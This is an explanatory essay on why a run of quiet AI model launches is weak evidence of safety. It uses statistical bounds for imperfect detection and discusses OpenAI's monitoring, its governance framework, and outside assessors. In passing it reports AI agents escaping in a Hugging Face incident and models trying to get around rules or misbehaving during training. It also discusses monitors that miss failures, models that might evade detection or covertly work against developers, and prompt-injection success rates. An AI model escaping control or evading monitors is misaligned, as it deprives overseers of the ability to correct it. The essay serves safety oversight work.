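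If the chance of such a disaster were 50% a year, there would be a one in eight chance of three years passing without one. If it were 20% a year, the chance would be about half. The years without a disaster are therefore evidence against a confident short-term forecast, but only very weak evidence against the claim that the risk is serious.

Willison also offers a way to assess the danger without waiting for a disaster. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads material that may contain malicious instructions, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal the data. A company can count how many of its agents have all three. If the number is rising, its risk is probably rising too, even in a year without incidents.

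### How a model launch differs from a rocket launch

A launch crew knows within minutes whether a rocket has exploded, but a lab may miss a model's failure because it is a few lines in millions of pages of records or happens on a customer's computer. OpenAI now searches for failures in several steps, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Software looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read the full record to decide whether a person should step in.

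People outside the company see less than its staff do. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's public page listed nine incidents, which were not all the cases OpenAI had investigated. Staff chose which ones to publish by severity. An outsider can therefore conclude from a quiet launch only that nobody found a failure and made it public.

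A rocket may take years to make 20 flights, while a popular model can handle millions of requests soon after release, so common faults should appear much sooner in the model. A quiet first month is good evidence about a model's everyday behaviour. But the next model is a new system, whereas the next Falcon 9 is usually much like the last. Even the same model can become riskier after further training or when customers connect it to new tools. A quiet launch is therefore a better reason to keep using that model than to release its successor.

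Harm from a model can also take longer to appear. Suppose a lab has released one model a month for 20 months, and that half of all failures are discovered within six months of release, half of the rest in the next six months, and so on. If the lab knows of no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 22%, compared with 14% if every failure were discovered on launch day. The most recent launches add little evidence, because most of their failures would still be hidden.

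Attackers also study a model's defences and change their methods, whereas nobody is trying to make a rocket's seals fail. Willison calls it a failing grade when software detects 85% to 97% of prompt injections. Even if a filter stops 97% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A launch without incidents may mean that the defences are good, or that attackers haven't tried hard yet.

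Developers can adapt too, by strengthening a filter while a model is in use, whereas engineers cannot replace a seal during a launch. But this also means that the record of a quiet launch goes out of date, because both the attacks and the defences may have changed since.

The last difference is who investigates. After the shuttle accidents, outside investigators could study internal memos and question managers under public scrutiny. AI developers have mostly investigated themselves, apart from METR's brief inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Successful rocket launches rarely get an outside inquiry either, but rocket failures are harder to hide than AI failures. Outsiders may need access to an AI developer's records to learn that a failure happened, so a lack of critical findings proves little if nobody independent has looked.

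### What twenty quiet launches can rule out

The value of an uneventful run also depends on what the lab counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A lab that counted only disasters of that size could have a long run of successes even if its models often misbehaved. The examples here define failure more broadly, for example as a released model taking a seriously harmful action without permission.

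Suppose a lab has launched 20 models and knows of no failures. If all the launches are equally risky and staff would notice every failure, the formula for a clean run gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the chance of failure per launch.

Now suppose that staff would notice only 30% of failures. If p is the chance that a launch fails, the chance that it fails and someone notices is 0.3 × p. The quiet run limits only this smaller number, so:

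0.3 × p = 0.139, so p = 0.139 / 0.3 = 0.46

The same 20 launches now allow a failure rate of up to 46%. Other detection rates give these results:

| Share of failures that staff would notice | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 10% | None |

In the last row, a lab with 20 quiet launches cannot rule out that all of them failed. If it detects 30% of failures, it would need about 70 quiet launches to bring the upper bound back down to 14%. These upper bounds are not estimates of the failure rate.

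Better detection can therefore be more useful than additional launches. The lab also needs to know its detection rate, which it can estimate by planting known failures in the records and counting how many of them staff find. If staff find ten out of ten, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 74%, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 19%. The 19% bound holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%, because it combines two uncertain figures. The planted failures must be as hard to find as real ones.

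OpenAI has run tests somewhat like this. When it replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied that incident closely when it improved its monitoring. Even in a fair test, one success in one attempt would put the lower bound on the detection rate at only 5%.

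OpenAI also replayed several cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged all the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI did not publish the share of bad actions caught, so outsiders cannot estimate a detection rate from this result.

### When the next model can do more

Even these bounds assume that the next model is as risky as the earlier ones. Suppose that only the last three of the 20 models were capable of carrying out a serious cyberattack on their own. The other 17 launches did not test whether a model with that ability would misuse it. Three uneventful launches give an upper bound of 63%, even if staff would notice every failure. If staff would notice only 30% of failures, the three launches give no upper bound below 100%.

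GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer case because OpenAI said it was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI launch had tested how such a model would behave when customers used it, so the company can't use its earlier uneventful launches to put a direct upper bound on this risk.

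OpenAI could reply that abilities grow gradually, so launches of slightly weaker models still provide some evidence. Suppose that the most recent launch counts for 80% of a fully relevant one, the launch before it for 80% of that, and so on. The 20 launches then count as about four fully relevant ones, and the upper bound is 53%.

A more capable model may also be harder to monitor. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three risk levels for loss of control, and the middle one includes models that can reliably avoid detection, even by people who monitor their reasoning. The detection rate could therefore fall as the possible harm grows. OpenAI seems to recognize this, since it proposed in its anniversary essay that the first capability threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor a model.

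On the other hand, the new model may have better safeguards than earlier models had, so its risk could be lower despite its greater abilities. Evidence for this has to come from tests of the new model and its safeguards, because the earlier launches included neither.

### Writing down predictions

A lab can learn more from a quiet launch if its staff write down beforehand what they expect to happen. For example, they might predict that their monitors will flag about 20 attempts to get around restrictions in the first month. If the monitors flag only five, the result is worth investigating even though it looks like a success. If the prediction was sound, a count that low would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000, so either the model behaves better than staff expected or the monitors are missing attempts.

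OpenAI already has to do part of this. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, staff must document why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

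The framework doesn't require staff to compare this reasoning with what happened after every uneventful launch. For models that EU law covers, OpenAI updates its safety report if it has good reason to think its original justification no longer holds. It also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models, but it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A lab that releases models quickly could therefore replace one before anyone checks the predictions about it.

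OpenAI has stricter plans for research, which involve safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required every research job that runs agents to have an approved safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only training, not internal use or public release.

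A written prediction is useful only if people act when it turns out to be wrong. Shuttle flights continued after a seal lost almost twice as much rubber as Thiokol had calculated was possible. A lab should also write down which results would make it pause or withdraw a model.

### Counting anomalies and near misses

A count of near misses can show that a run of successes was partly luck. Suppose a lab finds eight near misses in 20 launches, and investigators think each had a 10% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that all eight would end well was 43%, so the quiet run is not surprising. The expected number of failures was 0.8, a rate of 4% per launch, although the lab recorded none. The 10% is a judgement, but investigators can debate and revise it as they learn more.

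The lab should record how much work its agents did and how closely staff monitored them, as well as the number of near misses. Ten near misses in a thousand hours of agent work are much more worrying than ten in a million hours, and better monitoring can raise the count even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not require such a count. OpenAI investigates safety incidents and checks whether it must report them to the authorities, but it commits to writing up the lessons only "if needed", so it could easily write nothing about an event that caused no harm. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. This process could provide the raw numbers for a count, which OpenAI's public page cannot do because it leaves out some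 of the cases that staff investigated.

In the September guidelines, OpenAI recommended storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can later change. Many of the 2026 incidents were discovered only when people searched old records, so a lab that keeps reliable records can still find near misses from a launch it once thought was uneventful.

### Recording each loosened limit

After a quiet launch, staff often have good reasons to relax a safeguard. OpenAI said its first safeguards for the long-running model were deliberately conservative, and that it was adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. The adjustment may well have been sensible, because people tend to ignore a monitor that often raises false alarms. But it also fits Starbuck and Milliken's idea of fine-tuning, in which repeated success makes existing precautions look excessive.

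Small changes can add up without anyone deciding to accept the total. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of serious problems, and staff loosen it five times, each time raising the share it misses by a fifth. It would end up missing about 12%, but someone who looked only at the latest change would see a rise of about two percentage points. If staff logged every change and the reason for it, they could see the whole trend and reverse a change if the reason turned out to be wrong.

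OpenAI must keep a log of this kind for its written policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers commonly say they will update their policies periodically and describe how. But these rules cover only the policy itself, and a team could make a monitor less sensitive, or let an experiment continue after an alert, without changing the policy.

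The log should also include decisions to overrule safety staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If leaders reject the advice and the launch goes well, the safety group may look too cautious, just as the imaginary project manager looked competent after a lucky escape.

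### Outside review when nothing went wrong

A lab could also ask outsiders to examine some of the launches that seemed to go well. Suppose reviewers pick five of the 20 quiet launches at random and would find every failure in the ones they study. If they find none, there could still be up to eight hidden failures among the 20, at 95% confidence. If they study ten and find none, there could be up to three. The reviewers should pick the launches, because a lab might prefer to show them its best ones.

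The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not require this; OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks or safeguards. OpenAI made a broader commitment in September 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

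OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the pilot that followed. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

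These assessments do not require an accident, so they are the closest thing in the company's plans to reviewing a success. Apollo's work is also directly relevant to the detection rate, because one of the claims Apollo will test is that people could spot the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. But this first phase focuses on training and internal use, so it is not a review of past public launches.

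In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the assessors will get only some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use.

Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's rules for publishing its findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
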